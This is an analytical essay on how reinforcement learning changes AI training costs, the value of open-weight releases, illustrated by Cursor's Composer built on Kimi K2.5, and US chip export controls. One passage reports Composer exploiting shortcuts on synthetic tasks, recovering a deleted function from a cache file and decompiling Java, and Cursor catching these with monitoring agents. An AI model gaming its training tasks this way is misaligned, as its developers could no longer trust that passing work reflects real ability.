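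According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts, and concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already prefers. Gernitis's small model is consistent with this. Before RL, it solved about 30% of problems with one attempt and 54% with four. After RL on final answers, it solved about 52% with one attempt, although the two tests used somewhat different settings.

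Nvidia researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most RL runs were too short to show anything new. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and it then solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it was not a plain base model. Failing every attempt also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 28% of the time.

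Allowing a very large number of attempts has the opposite weakness, because it rewards guessing. Answers to the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to any given problem at least once. A base model can therefore catch up with an RL-trained model on such a test without having found a valid solution.

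Later work supports parts of both positions. Shen and colleagues cite one study in which RL combined skills from pretraining into new ones, and another in which models suddenly mastered some problems after failing for a long time but never solved others. In their own chess results and the earlier work on the interplay of pretraining and RL, RL also seemed to add something new only on certain tasks.

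The two sides disagree less than their slogans imply. A base model assigns some probability to almost any text, so a "new" ability is usually one whose probability was too low to be useful. If the base model would find a solution once in a billion attempts, RL has in practice added the ability, even though it was arguably already there.

### RL as a costly search

This view of abilities also explains why RL can be so expensive and store so little. If a model solves a task once in N attempts, finding a solution takes about N rollouts on average, but singling it out takes only about log₂ N bits. Xiaomi spent about $2 to generate and grade each rollout. At that price, a one-in-a-thousand success costs about $2,000 to find and takes about 10 bits to single out. A one-in-a-million success costs a thousand times as much, about $2 million, but takes only twice as many bits, about 20.

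The same arithmetic applies to choosing among whole training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that picking the best of N finished models adds at most log₂ N bits, so choosing among eight adds at most three. Those three bits can still make a large difference to the score, and repeating the selection would require training all eight models.

Kulkarni and colleagues replaced RL with a search program. It proposed values for between one and four TinyLoRA numbers, measured how many of 256 problems the model then solved, and used a statistical model of the results to choose the next values. The search matched or beat RL with the same few numbers while using about 30% of the operations, so at least for these very small changes, RL used more compute than was needed to find good settings. In tests where the model always picked its most likely next token, the search passed RL's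 final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, compared with 101,000 for a typical RL run.

A small change to the weights can therefore hold the benefit of expensive RL training, and anyone who downloads the model gets that benefit without repeating the failed attempts. Developers can also copy abilities by training one model on another's outputs, which further suggests that results take less effort to pass on than to find.

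Each RL update changes what the model tries next, so RL can reach solutions that would take far too long to find by repeatedly sampling the base model. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter tasks first raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the whole task about 60% of the time. The compute needed to find a solution therefore depends heavily on the choice of training tasks.

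The result is also more general than a code that opens only one safe. Zhu and colleagues used more than 450,000 mathematics problems, and their add-on was far too small to store the answers, so it had to improve the model in a way that carried over to new problems of the same kind. But an add-on is useless by itself. The 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues trained work only with the Qwen model they came from, and most of what makes them valuable is in that model's other 7.6 billion weights.

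It is also uncertain how compact RL's result remains when training covers many kinds of work. Kulkarni and colleagues' search lost most of its advantage at 8 numbers and did worse than RL at 64 and 256, where RL produced much larger gains. Ord expects the shortage of information to limit the breadth of what models learn more than the depth, so that they improve more on the tasks their developers chose than on everything else. A developer can train on thousands of different environments to counter this, as Anthropic does, but each may add conventions and tools that the weights have to store. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their degree of compression in models with hundreds of billions of weights without losing performance.

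## What does a downloader save, and what must they still pay for?

Someone who downloads a finished model can skip all the training behind it. If the developer releases only the base model, the downloader skips the pretraining but still has to do the RL. That remaining work was small when RL took a few percent of training compute, and it grows with RL's share.

### Base-only and final releases

Let P be the compute a developer used for pretraining and R the compute it used for RL. For a recipient who wants that particular model and would otherwise have to repeat the training,

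final release spares P + R

base-only release spares P

The table divides a total of 100 units in three ways.

| RL share | Final release spares | Base-only release spares | Left to pay after a base-only release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 85% | 100 | 15 | 85 |

If RL accounts for 5% of the compute used for pretraining and RL combined, a developer who releases only the base model withholds very little of that compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's share was 3.6%, and anyone with DeepSeek-V3's base model could buy the same 100,000 chip-hours of RL for about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. At 50%, the share that xAI's slide suggested for Grok 4, releasing only the base model saves a downloader half as much compute as releasing the final model would. At 85%, the RL takes 5.7 times as much compute as the pretraining did, so a company that couldn't have afforded the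 pretraining couldn't afford the RL either.

These amounts assume the recipient starts with nothing. A laboratory that already has an equally good base model gains nothing from a base-only release, but a final release saves it R, which is 5 units at the lowest share in the table and 85 at the highest. As RL grows, finished weights therefore become valuable even to developers who can do their own pretraining.

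The amount of compute a downloader saves also depends on how the RL share rose. If pretraining stays at 100 units and RL grows from about 5 to 567, a downloader saves 100 units throughout if only the base model is released, while the saving from a released final model rises from 105 to 667. If the developer instead keeps the total budget fixed and moves compute from pretraining to RL, the saving from the final model stays the same, and the saving from the base model falls as pretraining shrinks.

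P + R is an upper limit on replacement compute, because methods improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the company's earlier Kimi K2, which it attributes to a new architecture and better data and training recipes. If that means the same ability takes 40% of the compute, someone with K3's methods could match K2 using 40 units of compute for every 100 used on K2. A recipient with only the base model may also avoid part of R by buying access to the finished model and training on its answers.

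### How much of Composer came from Kimi

Many companies download a model in order to train it further. Let A be the recipient's own further training. After a final release the recipient pays A instead of P + R + A, and the inherited part of the finished product is

inherited fraction = (P + R) ÷ (P + R + A)

Cursor, the American coding-tool maker, has published enough to try this out. It launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer intercepted traffic from Cursor's software and found a model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this and admitted that it should have disclosed it. Moonshot said in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts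 models for RL and inference.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If the inherited fraction is a quarter, A = 3(P + R).

For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor gave its own share of the total compute as 85%. That total includes Moonshot's training, because the chart on Cursor's *Composer* page has three segments, labelled Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, and Composer training and RL. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads the first two as 7.5% each. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* describes the figure as 85% of "the compute budget", which could be taken to mean Cursor's own spending. Cursor added about 5.7 times as much compute as it inherited (85 ÷ 15), far beyond the 25% test in the abandoned American rule on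 weights.

Both versions start from the same Kimi checkpoint. If Cursor calculated both figures the same way, its own compute rose from 3 to 5.7 times Moonshot's, a factor of 1.9.

The 85% covers both RL and the pretraining that Cursor did on top of Moonshot's, and Cursor hasn't published the split or said what unit the chart uses. If the chart counts chip time, all of Cursor's part was RL, and RL ran at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, Cursor would have added only about 1.1 times as many operations as Moonshot did, and nearly half of the total would be inherited.

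If the chart is accurate, the download saved Cursor at most 15 units out of 100. Without it, the company would have spent up to 18% more (100 units instead of 85). A company heading for a $60 billion sale could probably afford that, but pretraining from scratch also takes time and a lot of experimentation. Developers spend several times as much on research computing as on their final runs, and a newcomer to pretraining would have to repeat at least some of that research.

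However, Cursor did not need Moonshot's model in particular. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 as the other base models Cursor considered. If Moonshot had not released K2.5, Cursor could have started from one of those and perhaps trained a little longer. The 15 units are closer to what Cursor would have lost if nobody had released a strong open model.

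Some of Moonshot's RL may also have been useless to Cursor. K2.5 was a finished model that could already work as an agent, but Cursor then gave it more pretraining and its own RL, which may have overwritten some of what it learned from Moonshot's RL. If so, Cursor inherited P but only part of R.

All the candidates Cursor names were Chinese. VentureBeat attributes this to a shortage of large open models from Western companies. Meta had repeatedly delayed its two-trillion-weight Llama 4 Behemoth, Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion weights, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion weights per token, against 32 billion for Kimi K2.5. In this case, then, an American developer benefited from a Chinese developer's training compute and added several times as much on Nvidia's B300, one of the most advanced chips on the market.

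The more compute a company has, the less it gains from building on a model someone else trained. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, using ten times the total compute, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. If "total" has the same meaning as in the chart, Moonshot's 15 units would equal 1.5% of that model's training compute. In July 2026, Moon (2026) reported the partnership's first model in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

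### What the further training achieved

Cursor trained Composer 2 in two stages. The first was continued pretraining, mostly on code. Cursor used most of this stage's compute on passages of 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter phase on passages of 256,000 tokens and a brief one on examples of coding tasks. In the second stage, RL, the model worked on programming tasks in a copy of Cursor's product, with the same tools customers have, and never trained on the same task twice.

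Before the main run, Cursor tested whether continued pretraining helps RL, using a smaller Qwen model with 30 billion weights. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining and a small set of worked examples, then put each through an identical RL run. The copies that predicted code better before RL also earned higher rewards after it. Three points on one small model are weak evidence, but they agree with what Shen and colleagues found for chess and mathematics. This means that units of P and A in the algebra aren't interchangeable. Each unit of A achieves more with a better base model, so a download can be worth more than its share of the compute.

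The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for the starting point and the result, all measured in Cursor's own software:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 42.7 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 59.6 | 61.7 |

GLM-5 beat Kimi K2.5 on all three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi. Cursor wanted a model to train further, so it compared how well the candidates predicted its own code, how much they knew about programming libraries, and whether they could keep track of a file through dozens of edits. It also considered how efficiently each would run. A downloader who plans a lot of further training cares less about what the weights can do today.

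The gains are largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which most resembles the training tasks. They are smallest on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bug fixes. Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5 on that benchmark, almost the same as Composer 2's score, so most of that gain could come from how Cursor ran K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 still scores about 11 points above the 50.8 that Moonshot reports for K2.5.

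RL improved the best of several attempts as well as the average. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. But as in the earlier disputes over this measure, the result can't show whether the base model would have found the same solutions with enough attempts.

Composer 2.5 reached 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench. An outside tester, Artificial Analysis, gave it 63 on an index of coding agents, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 65, both at their highest reasoning settings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the average task cost $0.44 with Composer in its faster, more expensive mode and $4.14 with Opus. A company that started from open weights and had enough compute for several times the original training came close to the best closed models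 of the time in one field, coding.

### What else continued RL requires

A user who only wants answers from a released model doesn't need anything that went into its RL. A company that wants to continue the RL needs tasks, environments to run them in, graders and training software, none of which is in the weights.

The environments can take a lot of infrastructure to run. For each attempt at a task, Cursor starts a separate virtual machine with a full set of programming tools, including a browser. Each of its clusters can start more than 500 of these machines a second and manage hundreds of thousands. Cursor also runs a copy of its product's servers so that search and other tools behave the same way in training as they do for customers. Most of this work runs on ordinary processors, so it adds to the cost of RL without adding to the demand for AI chips.

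Tasks become less useful for training as the model improves. Composer began to get most of its training problems right during RL, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. To make some of them, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring agents, which a downloader would also have to build or buy.

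Grading needs the same upkeep. Cursor rewards correct code, clear communication and good style, and penalises the model for leaving to-do lists unfinished. When the model began writing its reasoning in code comments, Cursor added more rewards to stop it. Someone who downloads the finished weights gets the resulting behaviour but not the list of rewards, and would have to work out a new list before training the model on different tasks.

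Cursor has also trained versions of Composer on the reactions of people using its product, which a downloader can't get from any model release. It has put out improved versions several times a day.

Developers do publish some of the missing pieces. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes open software for running Kimi K3 and training it with RL, which was ready the day Moonshot released the model's weights. In March, Nvidia published training data and RL recipes with two of its Nemotron models, according to VentureBeat.

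A finished model can also help build environments and graders. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to turn a collection of code into usable environments by installing programs and checking that they run. A base model with no practice at carrying out tasks would be much worse at this. A final release may therefore save a company that plans its own RL some work on environments and graders, in addition to P + R.

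### The chips needed to use the model

Anyone who downloads a model still needs the compute to run it. Shadeform's *Model Guide* puts the memory for Kimi K2.5's weights at about 630 gigabytes and recommends a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips or newer ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more closely connected chips.

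That recommendation is about efficiency, and people have found ways to run K3 on less hardware. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of K3's weights at 2.5 bits each, so it fits on one server with eight H200s. Rounding weights so coarsely can make a model less accurate, and eight H200s are still far more than most people own.

Running K3 takes computation as well as memory. The model uses 104 billion weights for each token, so writing one takes about 208 billion operations, more than three times as many as for K2.5. It also reasons before every answer. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists three levels of reasoning effort and no way to turn reasoning off. Moonshot used the highest level, which is the default, for all its published scores. A downloader who chooses the lowest level to save chip time shouldn't expect the same results.

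How much the compute for running the model matters depends on how much the recipient uses it. Pretraining takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, so use overtakes pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 30 trillion training tokens, that is 90 trillion tokens, or 900 million tasks of 100,000 tokens each. A research group would never use that many, but a million people who each gave the model ten such tasks a day would do so in three months. Measured in chip time, use would overtake pretraining sooner, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. A release therefore saves a small laboratory nearly all of the compute it would ever need for the model, while a government that wants a whole economy to use the model must still supply most of the compute itself.

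Ord thinks RL has raised the cost of running a model, because much of the improvement it brings appears only when the model writes at length. In Ord's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34 percentage points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet on a set of hard mathematics problems. Only 6 of those points came from better answers of the same length, and the other 28 came from longer answers. On two other tests, longer answers accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer answers add to its costs every time someone asks a question.

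For a model with open weights, the argument implies that P + R overstates what some recipients get. A downloader with only enough chips to generate answers of the old length would have gained 6 of the 34 points. This split comes from one pair of models at one company, and Ord had to assume that the newer model was built from the older one. If other improvements were made between the two models, RL's direct contribution would be even smaller.

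Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given ability falls five- to tenfold each year, which would ease this burden. If a job costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it, a tenfold annual drop would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A fivefold annual drop would bring it to $2,000 after two years.

Epoch AI gives several causes for the fall, but only some of them help someone who already has a particular set of weights. Better inference software makes the same weights cheaper to run, as do faster chips for those who can buy or rent them. Other savings come from smaller models trained to imitate large ones and from models that reason more briefly, as Claude Sonnet 4 did compared with 3.7. To get those savings, a downloader must wait for another release or train the model further. Cursor chose further training, with a penalty during RL that discourages Composer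 from taking long on easy requests, so lower running costs can partly offset a larger A.

Epoch AI also expects limits to the trend, because models below a certain size may not work well as general agents, however well they imitate larger ones. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and they do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured drop in price may be larger than the real one.

Given this trend, someone content with today's level of ability can expect to need fewer chips for it next year. But keeping up with the strongest open model has meant moving from one eight-chip server for Kimi K2.5 to a recommended 64 chips or more for Kimi K3.

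## Does RL need the chips that export controls restrict?

RL combines two kinds of work that suit different hardware. Updating the weights resembles pretraining and runs best on the fast, closely linked chips that the United States has restricted since 2022. Writing and grading rollouts depends more on memory speed and can be split across separate machines. A developer may therefore be able to do part of its RL on chips poorly suited to pretraining.

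### What rollouts and updates need from a chip

Pretraining speed depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic, but the chips also need fast links between them. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips that hold its parts exchange results at every layer. After each training step, which often takes only seconds, all copies of the model must also combine their adjustments. RL updates need the same fast arithmetic and fast links.

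A chip generating rollouts spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The published specifications of five chips show why this matters for export controls. The American rules use a score called "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value.

| Chip | TPP | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) |
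|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 312 | 2.0 | 80 |
| Nvidia H800 | about 15,800 | 989 | 3.35 | 80 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 148 | 4.0 | 96 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 989 | 4.8 | 141 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 780 | 3.2 | 128 |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the export rules, does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H800 but reads memory about 20% faster. For a model that stores each weight in one byte and uses every weight for every token, the H20 is faster when a chip generates only a few rollouts at once, because memory speed limits both chips. The H800 becomes faster at about 22 simultaneous rollouts and is 6.7 times as fast at 150.

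The number of rollouts a chip can generate at once depends on its memory. The dimensions in *MiMo-V2.6* imply that the record of earlier tokens takes up about 3.3 gigabytes when a rollout reaches 65,000 tokens, roughly half the average length. The model's weights take up about 570 gigabytes at the precision Xiaomi uses for rollouts. After loading the weights, a server with eight H800s would have room for about 20 rollouts of that size, one with eight H20s for about 60, and one with eight H200s for about 170.

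MiMo's router also sends each token to only 8 of 384 sub-networks per layer. With 60 rollouts running at once, the average sub-network handles little more than one token at a time, so memory speed matters far more than arithmetic speed. If Xiaomi spread one copy of the model over 64 linked H800s, they would have room for almost 1,400 rollouts. Each sub-network would then handle about 28 tokens at a time, enough for the H800's faster arithmetic to make a difference.

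Rollouts on a large model can also benefit from fast links. Xiaomi reports that large batches let it use the chips' arithmetic well during rollouts. It also has a small model guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks together, so the chips do more arithmetic each time they fetch the weights. Patel and AJ expected Nvidia's NVL72, a system that links 72 advanced chips, to help RL because its shared memory holds more rollouts and larger graders. Chips with weak arithmetic can generate rollouts, but restricted hardware may still do it more cheaply.

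### Spreading RL over separate machines

The machines that generate rollouts need new weights only after an update. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 30 steps took just under six days, or a little under five hours each. Sending 570 gigabytes of weights over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about eight minutes.

The return traffic includes a record of which sub-networks the router chose for each token, which Xiaomi keeps so that the update can follow the same path. At two bytes per choice, this record takes up 3 to 4 terabytes per step and would take 40 to 55 minutes to send over the same connection. Screenshots can add gigabytes to a single rollout. The transfers would still fit into a five-hour step, and the rollouts can arrive gradually.

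RL can also tolerate delays. Xiaomi allowed rollouts to be generated with weights up to four updates old, so at five hours per update, a distant machine could be about 20 hours behind and still contribute. Pretraining in its usual form can't tolerate comparable delays.

In 2025 Prime Intellect tried this over the public internet with INTELLECT-2, which Patel and AJ cite as a demonstration that RL can be decentralised. Outside contributors around the world generated the rollouts on their own machines, and a central group of chips updated the model. The model had 32 billion weights and started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which had already been trained with RL. INTELLECT-2 improved on it only slightly in mathematics and programming, so the run is better evidence that the method works than that it produces large gains.

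Prime Intellect used 512 linked H200s to train INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion weights, about three times as many as its predecessor, INTELLECT-2. The company had already built software for distributed RL, but it evidently preferred to rent restricted chips in one place when it could.

Large developers have another reason to spread out the work. Patel and AJ report that when customer demand is low, at least one laboratory uses its idle chips to generate synthetic training data. Idle chips could also generate rollouts. Patel and AJ still expected pretraining to need the largest data centres and left open how far RL could be decentralised.

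Generating rollouts on Huawei chips and updating on Nvidia chips would add to the numerical differences between rollout and training. Xiaomi found that, even with identical weights, small differences between its rollout and training software could send the same token to different sub-networks. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that such differences can lower the level at which RL stops improving. Recording and replaying the router's choices, as Xiaomi does, should remove part of the error from mixing chips.

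### How much of MiMo's RL could move

Rollouts and grading made up 56.5% of the cost of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's main RL run. That is roughly the largest share of the run Xiaomi could move to chips with slow arithmetic or slow interconnects while keeping the weight updates on the original chips.

The practical figure is probably lower, because some of the rollout work is reading, which needs arithmetic that a chip like the H20 would do slowly. An agent has to read files and program output, and to reprocess unfinished rollouts after every update.

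Grading may be easier than rollouts to move to other chips. Xiaomi's graders run alongside the rollouts without delaying them, and their results can arrive late. The graders don't need the newest weights, so a developer could keep them on a separate group of chips.

The ceiling depends on Xiaomi's design and the prices it paid. The share of work that can be moved will be higher for a developer who discards more rollouts or uses more elaborate graders, and lower for one who trains several times on each rollout. If other chips took twice as long to produce the same rollouts at the same hourly price, moving the rollouts to them would raise the cost of the whole RL run by more than half.

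Any chip with enough memory and adequate links can do the update calculations, given enough time. The limit is therefore also wrong to assume that updates need restricted chips, although they do benefit from them. If arithmetic speed is the bottleneck, an H20 needs 6.7 hours for an update that takes an H800 one hour. A Huawei 910C has specifications much closer to the H800's, so for a Chinese developer the harder questions are how well the 910C's software works and how many of the chips are available.

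### RL on Chinese chips

Huawei has run both halves of RL on its own chips. In 2025 its engineers tested their MindSpeed RL software on 384 Ascend chips, with models as large as the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. The test measured speed, so it doesn't show that the chips could produce a leading model. Huawei also reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-weight model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation, with results comparable to DeepSeek-R1's.

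Other developers have found the switch harder. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training, while using Huawei's chips for inference. RL could be split the same way, with rollouts on Huawei's chips, since rollouts are inference, but the reports didn't say that DeepSeek did this. In June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote that DeepSeek still served its customers only on Nvidia chips because they performed better.

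There are enough Chinese chips for an RL run of Xiaomi's size. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, MiMo's rollouts and grading took about 740,000 chip-hours. If an Ascend 910C were half as productive as an H800, about 10,000 of them could do this in six days. Patel and AJ estimated that China would make 380,000 of these chips in 2025 and forecast several million for 2026. They also estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by evading export controls.

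But Chinese developers need chips for much more than one RL run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its V3.2 report, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower general knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that it planned to scale up pretraining in response. Patel and AJ write that DeepSeek served its models at about 20 tokens a second, slow enough to annoy users, so that it could process many requests together and keep more chips for its own research.

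Patel and AJ expected the shortage to hurt RL in particular, by reducing rollouts and slowing experiments. They thought this would matter little at first, because in 2025 RL still needed only tens of thousands of chips. Their argument is about the total supply of inference chips, which are also used to serve customers. A developer can move its rollouts to slower chips only if it has some to spare.

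### From limits on arithmetic to limits on memory

The first American controls suited an era of pretraining. The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic and had very fast links, including the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links and added one on performance per unit of chip area, which restricted the A800 and H800.

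Nvidia's next attempt, the H20, scored 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400 in the revised rule, which set no limit on memory speed. Patel and AJ rate the H20 above the H100 for inference. So for about a year and a half, the controls blocked chips suited to pretraining but allowed one well suited to rollouts.

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* describes as the next step after the 2022 and 2023 rules. The restriction applied to memory sold separately, not to memory already built into a chip like the H20. It mainly affected Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, whose processors need high-bandwidth memory to generate text quickly.

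The US government closed the gap for finished chips in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20, and other chips with similar memory or link speeds, would need a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China.

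The Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must score below 21,000 for arithmetic and have a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The memory limit is more than 60% above the H20's speed, and the arithmetic limit is almost nine times the H20's score. The US had blocked the H20 in April 2025, partly because of its fast memory, but the new rule allowed applications to export the H200, which is better at both rollouts and updates.

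### The rules in December 2026

Most of the current export controls come from two 2026 rules. The January rule covers chips sent to China. The 19 November rule covers data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and adds licence requirements for five countries because chips sent there could end up in China.

| What an exporter wants to do | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Send an H200, or a less advanced controlled chip, from the US to a user in China | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
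| Send a faster controlled chip to China | Presumption of denial |
| Send a controlled chip to a Chinese-headquartered company outside China | Presumption of denial |
| Supply a data centre that will give such companies more than 12 million points of TPP | Licence required |
| Send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence required, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers |
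| Send model weights abroad | No specific control on weights |

The conditions for sales to China limit their volume. For each product, the total arithmetic performance exported to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must also test samples of each shipment, and the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders.

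If the buyer rents out computing, one condition requires the exporter to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not named on the licence, unless the Bureau authorises it. Read literally, that could stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model it trained on licensed H200s. The rule is unclear on whether a model counts as "trained on" chips used only to generate its rollouts.

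Approvals have far outnumbered deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the Bureau licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but that the records list them as not shipped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (July 2026) reports Kessler's testimony to Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

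By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Much of this gap is due to Beijing, which wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic ones. In November, EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported that an estimated 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

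Even the small shipments include enough chips for the RL runs that open-weight developers have documented. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H800 and has faster memory, so 10,000 H200s could repeat MiMo-V2.6-Pro's main RL run in about five and a half days and its pretraining in roughly four to eight weeks.

Rented chips were easier to get until November. The Bureau had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips abroad that it couldn't import. Under the new rule, data centres that already provide such access above the threshold need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements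 were legal.

The threshold of twelve million points equals about 760 H200s, which would take about six weeks to do MiMo's rollouts and grading. Distributed across eight separate data centres of that size, the same work could take five days, with each site just within the limit. But the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Sites that receive weights from one trainer and send rollouts back seem to fit that description, though the rule was not written with RL in mind and the Bureau is still taking comments on it.

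Chinese laboratories may respond to export controls by training at home and running inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the firm SemiAnalysis. The firm also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, that would be about a million chips.

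### Where the rollouts ran

The amount of controlled compute behind an RL-heavy model depends on which chips ran each part of the training. The table applies Xiaomi's cost split to three RL shares and compares two arrangements. In the first, pretraining and updates use restricted chips, while rollouts and grading use other chips. In the second, only rollouts and grading use restricted chips, as might happen if a Chinese company trained at home on domestic chips and rented better ones abroad for inference.

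| RL share | Controlled share if rollouts and grading ran on other chips | Controlled share if only rollouts and grading ran on restricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8–18% (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 90–95% | 5–10% |
| 50% | 72% | 28% |
| 85% | 52% | 48% |

For a model like MiMo, moving the rollouts to unrestricted chips would make little difference, because pretraining still accounts for most of the compute. At an RL share of 50%, the move would reduce the compute done on restricted chips by more than a quarter. At 85%, about half would still be done on them unless the developer also moved the updates or the pretraining. A higher RL share therefore makes a model less dependent on restricted chips only if the developer uses other chips for the rollouts.

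Developers rarely publish enough to fill in such a table. Xiaomi's report mentions CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which suggests Nvidia chips, but it doesn't give the chip model or the country they were in. If they were H20s, which is only a guess, that would help explain the unusually low utilisation calculated earlier. At $2 an hour, the implied utilisation during the updates would be about 7–9% of an H20's peak, compared with 1.0–1.4% of an H800's. A lower hourly price for H20s would reduce that estimate.

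Whether a chip counts as restricted also depends on the date. Chinese companies could buy H20s freely in 2024, but the chips have needed an export licence since April 2025. Compute on an H20 that was already in China by then is controlled under today's rules, even though the buyer did not have to evade any restriction. Huawei's Ascend chips are also hard to classify. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could break American rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

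How much a laboratory saves by downloading released weights depends on its own chips, not on where the original rollouts were generated. A laboratory with plenty of H20s or Ascend chips but few H200s could generate its own rollouts, so the release would save it scarce hardware mainly on pretraining and updates. If it had no spare chips of any kind, the release would also save it the compute for rollouts.

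## Do the arguments for denying chips survive the shift toward RL?

The case for keeping advanced AI chips out of a country such as China has four premises:

1. Leading AI capability takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Most of that compute goes into one pretraining run on restricted chips.
3. A country without enough of those chips can't carry out such a run.
4. It can't get the same capability in any other way.

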